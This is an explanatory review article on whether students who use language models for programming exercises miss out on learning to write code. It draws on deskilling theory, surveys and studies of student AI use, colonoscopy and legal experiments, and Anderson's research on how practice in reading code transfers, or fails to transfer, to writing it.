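# Does using language models for programming coursework stop students learning to program?

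## What a programming course trains and how it is tested

Introductory programming courses teach beginners mostly through exercises. The instructor describes a small task, the student writes a program to do it, usually in a language such as Python, C or Java, and a person or an automatic checker marks the result. Large language models ("models" for short), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, write and explain code on request and can now do nearly all of these exercises. Many instructors, and a fair number of students, worry that people who let a model do the work will pass the course without learning to program.

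Whether using language models stops students learning to program depends partly on what "learning to program" means. Production skill is the ability to write a working program for a new problem without help. Comprehension is the ability to read, trace, explain or find errors in existing code. A student can have good comprehension and very little production skill, so a test of one may miss a problem with the other.

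### Why there are so many small exercises

*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a first-year Python course at a Japanese university from 2023 to 2025. Students spend half of every 90-minute lesson writing code and complete 57 exercises in a semester, such as writing one function to a given specification. Assignments get larger as a course goes on. At Utah State University, those listed in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews and a Flipped Classroom* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) begin with drawing a snowman and work up to small games.

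The classic argument for teaching this way comes from Soloway's *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations* (1986). He held that beginners have little trouble with the grammar of a programming language but struggle to put the pieces together. Experts know many stock solutions, which he called plans, such as a loop that adds up numbers until a stopping value appears or a check that prevents division by zero. According to research reviewed in *Planning on Paper* (2026), programmers rely more on retrieving plans they already know as they gain experience. Beginners have no plans to retrieve yet, so they need tasks small enough to solve from scratch, and enough of them for the solutions to become familiar.

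One of these tasks has been in use since the early 1980s, when Soloway's group introduced it. Researchers call it the Rainfall Problem. In the version that *Automating Program Structure Classification* (2021) reprints, the student gets a list of daily rainfall readings and must return their average, leaving out negative values and stopping at the marker −999 if it turns up. In Python a solution looks like this:

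```
def average_rainfall(readings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r == -999:
            break
        if r >= 0:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1
    if count == 0:
        return "no valid readings"
    return total / count
```

The Rainfall Problem can be solved in a dozen lines, but *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is?* (Seppälä, Ihantola and colleagues, 2015) counts six subgoals in it: stop at the marker, skip the negatives, add, count, handle the case with nothing to average, and divide. Each is easy alone, but four of them have to happen inside the same loop. Soloway reported, from analyses of thousands of student programs, that beginners go wrong when merging plans, the pieces of code that achieve each subgoal.

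### Handing the exercise over

A student who delegates the rainfall exercise pastes the task description into a chat window, copies the resulting function into an editor, runs it and submits it. If it fails, the student pastes the error message into the chat too. In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed chat logs with 16 computing students and named this loop "Copy → Run → Error → Fix". Six of the nine students who had used a model on a programming project worked this way, aiming for a finished program whether or not they understood it. The other three copied selectively and did some of the work themselves. For short programming exercises, the three students who brought them preferred, given time, to study the model's code and then write their own, though one would copy code to meet a deadline. A sample of 16 volunteers can't show how common delegation is.

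Models used to fail some of these tasks. *The Robots are Here* (2023) tested Copilot on 23 exam problems and seven variants of the rainfall task, and it solved 20 of the exam problems but only four of the variants. In one variant it still skipped negative readings, although the task was to count them as dry days. A student in 2026 can expect a correct program from a model for any of them.

Students can delegate an exercise to a model (substituting use), or do it themselves and ask the model for explanations, hints or checks (complementary use). Surveys strongly suggest that most students do one or the other. Among students entering the Japanese course, the share who already used AI actively rose from 36.8% in 2023 to 63.9% in 2024 and 91.7% in 2025. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* surveyed about 3,800 American students in all subjects in October 2025 and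 found that 57% used AI for coursework at least weekly, with technology majors among the heaviest users. Of all the students surveyed, 53% said their school discourages or bans it. In Britain, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Only 17% had used AI to write computer code that year, but most of the undergraduates weren't studying subjects that require code.

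Figures for computing students are more useful here, but they vary a lot with the wording of the question. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 410 computing students at 23 Dutch institutions. At research universities, 49.6% had a model generate code at least once a week and 51.2% used one to find or fix errors; at vocational colleges, 69% used one weekly for bugs. *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (2026) covers two online courses in which 76% and 89% of the learners who used AI used it for debugging, but only 11% and 12% used it to get code solutions. People who choose to take an online course probably have less reason to have AI do the work for them, and "generating code" can mean three lines or a whole exercise.

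Students' use of models also depends on the task. Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, asked the same 211 students at Virginia Tech about seven assignments in fall 2025. They found that 89.6% had used a model on a hard algorithms homework, 80.6% on a web page exercise, and 15.2% on a step-by-step version control exercise. Most users described the model as an "assistant", but the survey didn't define the word, so a student who took a complete solution could have chosen it in good faith.

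Students may not admit to AI use that breaks the rules, and only 51.2% of the Dutch university students said they had never used AI when they weren't supposed to. Logs don't depend on what students admit, but they are also imperfect measures of AI use. At Utah State, software recorded how code entered the editor. Pasted characters made up 61.0% of the total in fall 2024, when the course banned AI, and 68.1% in fall 2025, when the course allowed it. But the software counted any insertion of more than two characters as a paste, wherever it came from, so the figures include code that students moved within their own programs. In the Japanese course, requests for the model to write code fell from 42.67% of students' messages in 2023 to 7.87% in 2024, then rose to 17.28% in 2025, as students turned more to checking their code and making sense of error messages. Those logs cover only the chatbot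 that the course provided, and students could have used others.

Help with bugs looks like the most common use of language models in programming work. Between about a tenth and a half of computing students, depending on the course and the question, say that a model writes code for them. None of these studies measured how many exercises students have a model complete entirely.

### Six questions about one program

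An examiner who wants to know what a student has learned from the rainfall exercise can ask about it in several ways.

| Kind of question | The question | A correct answer | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | What does the function return for [4, −1, 8, 0, −999, 5]? | 4.0 | Comprehension |
| Explain | What is this function for? Answer in one sentence. | It averages the valid readings before the marker. | Comprehension |
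| Find the bug | Someone has typed `r > 0` for `r >= 0`. What goes wrong? | Dry days drop out of the count, so the average comes out too high. | Comprehension |
| Modify | Count a negative reading as a dry day. | Turn negatives into 0 after the marker check. | Mostly comprehension |
| Write | Here is the task description and an empty file. | Any program that does the task | Production |
| Transfer | Read letters until "#". Output "T" if all of them are "T", and "F" if any is "F". | A loop with a marker and a true/false flag | Production |

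A wrong answer to a good tracing question shows what the student misunderstood. For the list in the table, a student who answers 2.75 has included the −1 in the average, and one who answers 4.25 has kept reading past the marker. Explaining code requires more, because a student can describe every line correctly ("it adds r to the total if r is at least zero") without seeing that the code computes an average.

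Debugging questions can ask students for an input that exposes a fault instead of asking for the faulty line. In an exercise from *BugSpotter* (2024), a system that generates debugging exercises, students get the rainfall task and a faulty C program, and must design such an input. The list 1, 2, 3, followed by the marker −999, doesn't expose the fault because the faulty and correct programs both print 2.00. The list 1, 2, −999 does, because the faulty program divides whole numbers, which in C discards the fraction, and so prints 1.00 instead of 1.50. The program also never checks whether there are any numbers to average, so a list containing only the marker makes it divide by zero. Real student errors also make good material. Soloway printed a student's program that checked for negative values only once, before the main loop, so it didn't catch any after the first reading.

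Modifying a program is hard to classify as either comprehension or production, because the student writes code but someone else has already chosen the plan and laid out the loop. Changing one line is close to comprehension, while adding a report of the wettest week would be much closer to production.

Only the last two questions require writing a program from scratch. Transfer means using a skill on a problem that differs from the ones practised. Soloway's "T" and "F" problem looks very different from the rainfall problem because it has no numbers, rain or average, but it needs nearly the same program. Both programs read input until a marker, update something on each pass, and must handle empty input.

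Many students found it hard to write the rainfall program unaided long before language models existed. Seppälä and colleagues collected the results. In one 1980s experiment, 8 of 58 students (14%) in a first course using ordinary Pascal got it right. In a later exam with very little time, none of 149 did. About half succeeded in Fisler's study of courses that taught systematic program design, and at least about half did at the three institutions where Seppälä and colleagues ran their own test. The studies differed in task, time limit, marking and teaching, so a success rate from one course is a poor guide to another, and any claim that language models have lowered such a rate needs a comparison group.

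An exam also needs the right kind of question. The two supervised exams at Utah State used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions on Python's rules, basic concepts and tracing, so they tested comprehension almost entirely. If marks on exams like these hold steady after a course lets students use models, that is encouraging evidence about their ability to read code, but it doesn't show whether they can write it.

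### Reading a test score

Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while the model is available. An employer may care about it a great deal, but it depends on both the student and the model. An unaided test, which the student takes without any model, measures what the student has learned. When a student delegates an exercise to a model, full marks are no evidence of production skill or comprehension, because the student need not have written the code or even read it. Full marks used to be decent evidence of both, at least when students did their own work.

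On an immediate test, ten minutes after practice, a student may reproduce the rainfall loop from memory but forget it by the following week. A retention test is an unaided test given days or weeks after practice. It is more informative than an immediate test for a course meant to prepare students for the next one.

The cause of a difference in exam results can also be unclear. If students who delegated most of their exercises do worst on the exam, they may have missed the practice, or they may have delegated because they were already struggling. There is evidence that struggling students are quicker to delegate. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues describe a study of 40 beginners by Margulieux and colleagues in which students with better grades, or more confidence, used AI less often and later. These explanations are hard to separate in an observational study, which records what people choose to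 do. Comparing one year's class with the next has a similar weakness. Utah State lifted its ban on AI in the same semester that it introduced weekly interviews about students' code and moved its lectures onto video, so a change in marks, or the lack of one, could come from any of the three.

A randomized experiment assigns people to conditions by chance. If a coin toss decides which students practise with a model, both groups should have similar numbers of strong and weak students, so a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the model. These experiments are usually less realistic than a normal course. They tend to be short, with artificial tasks and participants who know they are being observed.

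Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Imagine that 40 students practise with a model and 40 without, and that a week later all 80 write the rainfall program and a few others unaided, for a mark out of 100. The model group averages 62 and the other group 70. Within each group the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a student's mark and the group's average, is 16. Then

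d = (62 − 70) / 16 = −0.5

The minus sign means that the model group did worse. If marks follow a bell curve, the average student in the model group would beat about 31% of the other group, compared with 50% if practising with a model made no difference. If the marks had clustered more tightly, with a standard deviation of 8, the same eight-point gap would give d = −1, and the average student in the model group would beat 16% of the other group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

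Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare results from a test scored out of 100 with results from one scored out of 7, but it does not make a tracing test comparable with a writing test or show how uncertain the result is. With 40 students in each group, a measured d of −0.5 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −0.95 to −0.05. With 20 in each group, the range is about −1.13 to +0.13, so the experiment could not rule out that the model did no harm.

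## The deskilling argument and how it changes for students

The worry about students and language models is a variation on an older argument about workers. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. Beginners have little programming skill to lose, so the concern for them is never-skilling, a newer term for failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training.

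### Two meanings of deskilling

The best-known version of the argument is about jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) argued that managers had been taking the skill out of work for a century. His main target was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Under Taylor's system, managers collected what workers knew about doing a job, kept it in a planning office, and sent back written instructions that fixed each task, the method and the time allowed. Braverman described this as separating conception (working out how to do something) from execution (doing it).

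The purpose was to save money. An employer who splits a skilled job into parts no longer has to pay a skilled wage for the easy parts. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who were cheaper, ran almost all the machines in the shop. Deskilling in this economic sense means that the job needs less skill. The old machinist may keep all his skill while the firm replaces him with someone who never had it.

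Taylor replied that the labourer who takes over part of the machinist's work has moved up, and that the machinist can move up too. Later critics made a similar point when they complained that Braverman's book overstated deskilling and neglected "reskilling", as John Bellamy Foster reports in his introduction to the 1998 edition.

In the psychological sense, deskilling is a person's loss of skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators in industrial plants who watch an automatic control system and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may handle them like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, and this takes more skill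 than usual.

Bainbridge thought that knowledge also depends on use. People retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and the kind that helps with an unfamiliar fault "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". She expected people taught in a classroom without practical exercises to understand and remember little.

A job can come to need less skill without the worker losing any, and a worker can lose a skill the job still needs. Bainbridge's operators were in the second position, which is the dangerous one. For students, whether they learn to write programs is a psychological question and whether anyone will need them to is an economic one, so evidence on one doesn't settle the other.

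Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and she reported concern that later generations of operators would not have the same skills. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that a May 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* applied this new term to trainee doctors who rely on AI during their formative years. The article also described "mis-skilling", in which a trainee accepts an AI's mistake and remembers it as fact. It acknowledged that there was no direct evidence from medical training, and drew on learning theory and early results from other fields, such as an experiment with software developers learning a new library.

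### The argument restated for students

Applied to programming courses, the argument has four premises:

1. Students learn to write programs by writing programs themselves. (See "Why reading a solution and writing one are different skills".)
2. A student who has a model do an exercise misses the practice in it. (See "Handing over the exercise, asking for explanations, and tutors that withhold the answer".)
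3. Nothing the student does instead, such as reading the model's code, makes up for the missing practice. (See "What students understand of code a model wrote for them" for comprehension, and "Whether students can write code alone after practising with a model" for production skill.)
4. The ability to write programs unaided is still worth having. (See "Whether students still need to write code unaided".)

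If the first three premises are true, students who delegate will end up with less production skill than they would have had otherwise. The fourth premise makes this a reason for concern. The section "What exams and practice records show over semesters and years" covers whether the predicted shortfall appears in real courses.

Whether delegation removes practice depends on what the student does with the model's code. A student who studies the model's rainfall function, closes the window and writes their own still gets a fair amount of practice. One who pastes it in hands over what Braverman called conception, such as deciding where the check for the marker goes, along with most of the execution. Unlike Taylor's machinists, the student does this voluntarily, and often against their teachers' wishes.

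The claim that nothing else replaces practice is the easiest to doubt. A student who isn't stuck on syntax errors might read more programs, or attempt bigger ones, and learn as much that way. But Cline (2026) argues, using legal work as an example, that reviewing drafts requires the expertise that writing them was supposed to build. A junior lawyer who reviews AI drafts from the start needs to spot a missing precedent or a slightly wrong summary of a ruling. Experienced lawyers can do this because they once made those mistakes in their own drafts and someone corrected them. Cline offers no data for this argument, but it also applies to a beginner who has to judge whether a model's loop is right.

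The value of being able to program without a model depends mostly on the economy and on how reliable models are. Compilers and calculators also took over work that people used to do by hand, and few people want to do all of it themselves again.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple equation shows how the same loss of practice affects experts and beginners:

S(next) = (1 − d)·S + g·P

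S is a person's skill this week, and S(next) is their skill a week later. They forget a share d of their skill each week. P is the share of the week's exercises they do alone, from 0 to 1, and g is the skill they gain from doing all of them alone. Suppose d is 0.05, g is 10 and the semester lasts 14 weeks. These numbers are made up, and the units of skill are arbitrary.

An expert who starts at 100 and stops practising has 95 after one week, about 90 after two and about 49 at the end. A beginner who starts at 0 and does every exercise has 10 after one week, 19.5 after two and about 102 at the end.

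| Person | Skill at the start | Share of exercises done alone | Skill after 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who stops practising | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| Expert who does half | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Beginner who does everything | 0 | 1 | 102 |
| Beginner who does a fifth | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |

The expert can stay at 100 by doing half the exercises, because the 5 points gained each week match the 5 forgotten. Bainbridge similarly suggested giving plant operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or else practice on a simulator. The beginner has no skill to maintain yet and needs the practice to build it.

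The equation assumes that delegated exercises teach nothing. If reading the model's solution instead teaches half as much as writing one, the beginner who does a fifth of the exercises and reads the solutions to the rest finishes at about 61. If reading teaches as much as writing, the beginner finishes at 102 and there is no problem. Much of the disagreement about never-skilling is about how much reading a solution teaches compared with writing one.

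The equation probably understates the harm of delegation in another way. If both beginners do every exercise in a second semester, the gap between them shrinks from 82 points to 40, because the equation gives everyone the same gain from the same exercise. But a second course builds on the first, and a student who can't write a loop may get very little out of exercises on sorting a list, so the gap could grow.

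### Why students differ from workers

A researcher can find out whether an expert has lost skill by comparing the expert's unaided performance before and after the machine was introduced. This doesn't work for beginners. In the example above, the student who did a fifth of the exercises went from 0 to 20, so tests at the start and end would show progress. Only a comparison with a similar student who did all the work would reveal the missing 82 points. A study of never-skilling therefore needs a control group, preferably a randomly assigned one.

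Students' work also has a different purpose. A company wants the code, and it might sensibly accept some loss of skill among its programmers to get more code sooner. An instructor who sets the rainfall problem already has a correct program, and the only point of the exercise is what the student learns from writing one. If a model writes it instead, the only benefit is the time saved. The case against delegation is therefore stronger for students than for workers. The remedy is also easier, because a programming exercise is already practice, whereas a plant has to lose output or pay for a simulator to give its operators manual practice.

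Unlike most workers, students also have to take tests. An operator's lost skill may go unnoticed for years, until the control system fails, but a supervised exam can reveal a student's missing skill within months. Expecting the exam gives students a reason to practise. An exam has these effects only if it requires the skill, which the supervised exams at Utah State hardly did.

### Evidence from other trades

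Deskilling in the psychological sense does happen. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The most widely cited evidence about AI and deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on for some days and off for others. They compared colonoscopies done without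 the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

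Missing a fifth of the cases they used to catch would be a serious loss for the doctors, but there are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of it. The study wasn't randomized, and Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate. Detection was also only 25.3% with the software on, although pooled trials of such tools show a gain of about 8 points. Weaker skills could explain that low rate, but so could anything else that affected all the doctors' work that winter.

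Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI help become less motivated and focused without it. They also argue, when discussing other possible causes, that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument also counts against deskilling, and it fits better with a lapse of attention.

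Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, instead proposed "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise the automated part less and focus on other parts of the job. The letter still recommended regular practice with the software off. In the same exchange, Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists their study as the only direct evidence of skill loss its search found.

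A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures, respectively. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so the Polish effect may disappear once they stop using it.

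The seven less experienced doctors in Norway are closer to students. They had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and their detection rate was 31.9% before they used the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Allowing for differences between patients, their unaided rate was about the same at the end as at the start, which Pedersen and colleagues count as neither upskilling nor deskilling. But the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and people early in their careers might have been expected to improve over that time, so the software may have stopped them learning. Their rate might also have stayed flat without the software, since Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after an initial 300 procedures. There is no way to tell without a comparison group of trainees who never had the software. Some of the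 seven also did very few procedures in the last phase.

Surgery provides better evidence that a machine can take practice away from trainees. In open surgery, trainees learn by doing more and more of the operation. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and needs much less help from the trainee. Beane (2018), in *Shadow Learning*, compared robotic with traditional surgery over two years of observation at five sites, and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. The robot greatly limited what trainees got to do, and the approved way of learning stopped working. Beane told his university, UC Santa Barbara, for an article that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice". Some found unofficial ways to learn.

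Beane studied how trainees learned but didn't run a controlled test of their skill, so his research gives better support for the claim that technology can remove practice than for any estimate of the resulting harm. The trainee surgeons' situation also differs from a student's because they didn't choose to give up the work, and a hospital has to consider the patient's safety before it lets a beginner take over. A programming instructor can have students write a loop themselves without putting anyone at risk.

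The closest thing to a test of both deskilling and never-skilling is an experiment with patent lawyers. Autor (2025) registered a plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, to recruit up to 350 junior and expert lawyers and randomly assign about two-thirds of them to an AI drafting tool, with training, for use in the experiment and in their daily work. The lawyers would do drafting tasks at the start and three months later, and expert raters would grade the drafts without knowing who had used AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises the results, which Autor and colleagues published in 2026. AI improved the drafts that lawyers wrote with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than juniors in the control group, but more of them scored either poorly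 or well.

After three months with the tool, senior lawyers became better at working without it, which is the opposite of what the deskilling argument predicts. The average effect on juniors was zero, but that average can hide harm to some and benefit to others. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. That is plausible, but the lawyers weren't randomly assigned to different ways of using the tool, so the study doesn't prove that their habits caused the difference.

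Learners can also gain from AI on average. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students did four legal tasks in sequence. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group had AI from the start and the other only for final editing. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. The early help may have given them a better grasp of the materials for that problem rather than a lasting improvement in legal reasoning. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat never-skilling as inevitable.

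### Measuring what people learn

Most data on AI use can't show whether language models stop students learning to program, because they come largely from people who already have the skills. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls this the stock–formation gap. AI companies can analyse millions of conversations and see what people produced, but not what they learned. The controlled studies that Fan reviewed measured learning, but with about a thousand participants at most. The usage data also come disproportionately from educated work. Across 670 American occupations, Fan found that average AI exposure was 12–13% in those that require a degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. The data therefore show gains by skilled workers more clearly than a failure to learn among beginners. Fan argues that existing measurements couldn't show whether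 AI is eroding skills across the population, and doesn't claim that it is.

Fan proposes testing the same students without AI before and after a period of using it. The difference between the two scores is what they learned, whatever they knew at the start. The later tests would cover immediate performance, retention and transfer. Students who agreed would also share their chat logs, and researchers would record whether the student or the AI did the planning, writing, checking and correcting. In the equation above, the tests measure S and the logs help to estimate P. Fan recommends planning the study to detect effects of d = 0.1 to 0.2, which would require thousands of students.

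The logs matter because a tool's design doesn't determine how students use it. A student can click through hints without thinking, or take a complete answer and check it carefully. Fan found that several experiments had randomized the kind of help people received, but none had randomized how much of the thinking people did themselves.

A before-and-after test still needs a comparison group, so Fan also proposes an experiment that randomly assigns students to receive complete answers, hints, feedback on their own attempt, or an evaluation of it. The experiment would include people at different levels of expertise, since help that suits an expert may overwhelm a beginner or do too much for them.

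Fan reanalysed chat logs and grades from 181 university students and found that they scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. This gap doesn't establish never-skilling, because the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes. Fan proposes matching exams to the topics students practised, and following the students for several semesters to see whether a shortfall in the first course fades or grows in the next.

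## Why reading a solution and writing one are different skills

A student who reads and understands every line of a model's rainfall function has learned something. How much that helps them write the next program alone depends on how practice changes their knowledge. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a detailed theory of how this happens, called ACT (Adaptive Control of Thought), and tested much of it on people learning to program.

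### Skill as a set of rules

The ACT theory separates facts from rules. A fact, such as "a counter starts at zero", isn't tied to any one use, so a person can think about it while reading, writing or explaining a program. A rule pairs a situation with an action. Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, calls these rules "productions", though they can serve reading as well as writing. He argues that beginners work slowly from facts and examples, and become fluent by building rules.

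The rainfall program has a line that counts valid readings. A rule for reading it, in Anderson's format, might be:

```
IF    the goal is to say what a variable holds after a loop
      and the variable starts at 0
      and the loop adds 1 to it whenever a test succeeds
THEN  the variable holds the number of items that pass the test
```

A rule for writing the same line might be:

```
IF    the goal is to count the items in a list that pass a test
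THEN  write "count = 0" above a loop over the list
      and set two subgoals:
      1. write the test inside the loop
      2. write "count = count + 1" under the test
```

The rules for reading and writing a counting loop rest on the same fact about counters, but they apply in different situations. The reading rule needs existing code, so a student facing an empty file can't use it. In ACT, a rule gets stronger, and so faster, each time it applies successfully. Reading fifty counting loops therefore strengthens the reading rule but not the writing rule.

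Anderson uses a learner he calls BR to illustrate how people acquire rules. BR had practised LISP, a programming language built around lists, for about five hours when she had to define her first function, which would return the first item of a list. She had a template and an example that converted Fahrenheit to Celsius, and she matched the example to her own problem piece by piece. She put brackets around a name that didn't need them, got an error message, tried a fix that had worked before, got a wrong answer, and kept going until the function worked.

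According to Anderson, BR learned new rules, including one for laying out any function of one variable, so she no longer needed the example. Among students who did this exercise and then a slightly harder one in his tutoring program, the median time to type the outline of the function fell from 237 seconds to 96, and the median number of errors in it fell from two to none.

BR's rules came from the steps she took herself. A student who pastes in the finished function takes different steps and, if Anderson is right, builds different rules. He warned that learners who copy answers will only become "more efficient at copying answers". Students who repeatedly copy code, run it and paste back the error message presumably get better at those steps.

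### How much practice in one skill helps the other

Anderson's theory predicts that practice on one task will help with another to the extent that the two use the same rules, regardless of how similar the tasks look.

Singley and Anderson tested this with text editors. Two of them, ED and EDT, edited one line at a time and had different commands, but required nearly the same sequence of decisions except when finding the line to change. EMACS, which showed a full screen of text, had little in common with them beyond the need to work out what to change. Five groups practised for six days. People who switched from one line editor to the other on the third day were almost as fast as people who had used the same one all along. When the line-editor groups moved to EMACS on the fifth day, they were far slower than people who had used it from the start, though faster than those people had been on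 their first day. A control group that had spent four days retyping an edited text did nearly as well on EMACS as the line-editor groups.

McKendree and Anderson applied the same reasoning to reading and writing code. For four days, participants worked out what short LISP expressions return. CAR takes the first item of a list and LIST puts items together into a new one, so the answer to

```
(LIST (CAR '(A B)) '(B C))
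```

is `(A (B C))`. At the end of the first and fourth days, participants also did a few problems in the other direction: given the lists `(A B)` and `(B C)`, write an expression that produces `(A (B C))`. Over the four days their accuracy at reading expressions rose from 58% to 85%, and their average time fell from 18.2 seconds to 10.0. Their accuracy at writing them went from 71% to 74%.

The experiment shows that three more days of reading practice greatly improved reading and improved writing little or not at all. Anderson's conclusion that there was no transfer is too strong. Participants took the first writing test after a full day of reading practice, so the 71% already included any gain from that day. There were also only a few writing problems, so a moderate gain could have shown up as only a three-point rise.

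Reading practice also made participants faster at the particular combinations of functions they saw most. They saw some combinations of two functions three times as often as others, and worked out the frequent ones in 6.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.61 for the rest. This difference came from practice with the combinations, because participants had seen the individual functions equally often.

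Explanations of how code runs also seem less useful for writing code than explanations of how to construct it. Pirolli and Anderson taught students about recursion, in which a function calls itself. Some students read a textbook account of how these functions run, and others read advice on how to build them. Those who read the advice wrote four recursive programs in 57 minutes, while the others took 85 minutes. A student who asks a model to explain its solution will probably get an account of how the code runs, unless they ask how someone would come up with it.

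Later experiments found more transfer. In *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills* (1995), Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm studied the same two skills, reading and writing LISP instructions. They used a computer simulation of both tasks, based on Anderson's theory, to predict in detail how much practice on one should help with the other. They then trained and tested people, who transferred substantially more than predicted. In a final study, they traced the extra transfer to facts that learners had thought about and elaborated, and could use for either task. The researchers concluded that Anderson's approach exaggerates how closely knowledge is tied to a particular use.

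Pennington's result doesn't mean that reading and writing practice are interchangeable. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, describe a 1988 experiment by Kessler in which people who practised reading LISP got much better at reading it, and people who practised writing it got much better at writing it. They note that Pennington's group found the same pattern, along with some transfer from one skill to the other. These experiments suggest that students learn something from carefully reading a solution, though less than from writing one, whereas the equation in the previous section assumed that they learn nothing from exercises they hand over.

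The amount of transfer may also change as people learn. Anderson and colleagues had participants memorise two session times for each of eight sports, such as Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. for skydiving. They then told participants that each pair of times illustrated a rule. For skydiving, the second session is always two days later and one hour earlier in the day. Participants practised using most of the rules in only one direction, predicting either the second time from the first or the first from the second. An advantage for the practised direction developed gradually over several days. In an earlier study, it had appeared after 40 or more trials.

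Beginners rely on a remembered example or a general statement, and they can use either one both to read code and to write it. So someone who has just studied a counting loop may be able to write one slowly by thinking back to it, but they won't write loops quickly and reliably until they have written a good number of them. A test soon after a little reading could therefore make reading and writing look more interchangeable than they are in the long run.

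### Why reading and writing marks go together

Students who read code well usually write it well too, so teachers may doubt that the two skills are so separate. Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) studied the exam papers of 38 students at the end of a first semester of Java in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*.

| Type of question | Average mark | Correlation with writing marks |
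|---|---|---|
| Trace code without loops | 77% | 0.30 |
| Trace code with loops | 48% | 0.63 |
| Explain code in plain English | 40% | 0.56 |
| Write code | 37% | – |

The 0.30 was too weak to be statistically significant in the study. Marks for tracing loops and for explaining code together accounted for 46% of the variation in writing marks. Lopez and colleagues suggested that the skills might form a hierarchy, with basic knowledge at the bottom, tracing and explaining in the middle, and writing at the top. Lister and others had already proposed that reading comes before writing, since a student who can't follow a loop is unlikely to be able to write one. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that reading code well is enough to be able to write it. The same researchers accepted that some students read well and still can't write new code of similar difficulty.

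Correlations like these can't show that training one skill improves the other. Students who study more, or who find abstract problems easier, tend to do better on every kind of question. Practice in writing code could also improve reading. Lopez and colleagues tried to remove the effect of general ability by adjusting for marks on a short essay question, but one essay is a crude measure. They also warned against treating their diagram as proof of causation.

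Marks for tracing and writing code may have a common cause. Marks for tracing loops were the best predictor of marks on the exam's two writing questions, yet neither question needed a loop. One asked for a method that builds a "hip hop name" from pieces of other names, and the other for single lines of code to test a set of methods. Skill at tracing loops can't have helped directly with either, so both marks probably reflect something broader, such as how well the student had kept up with the course.

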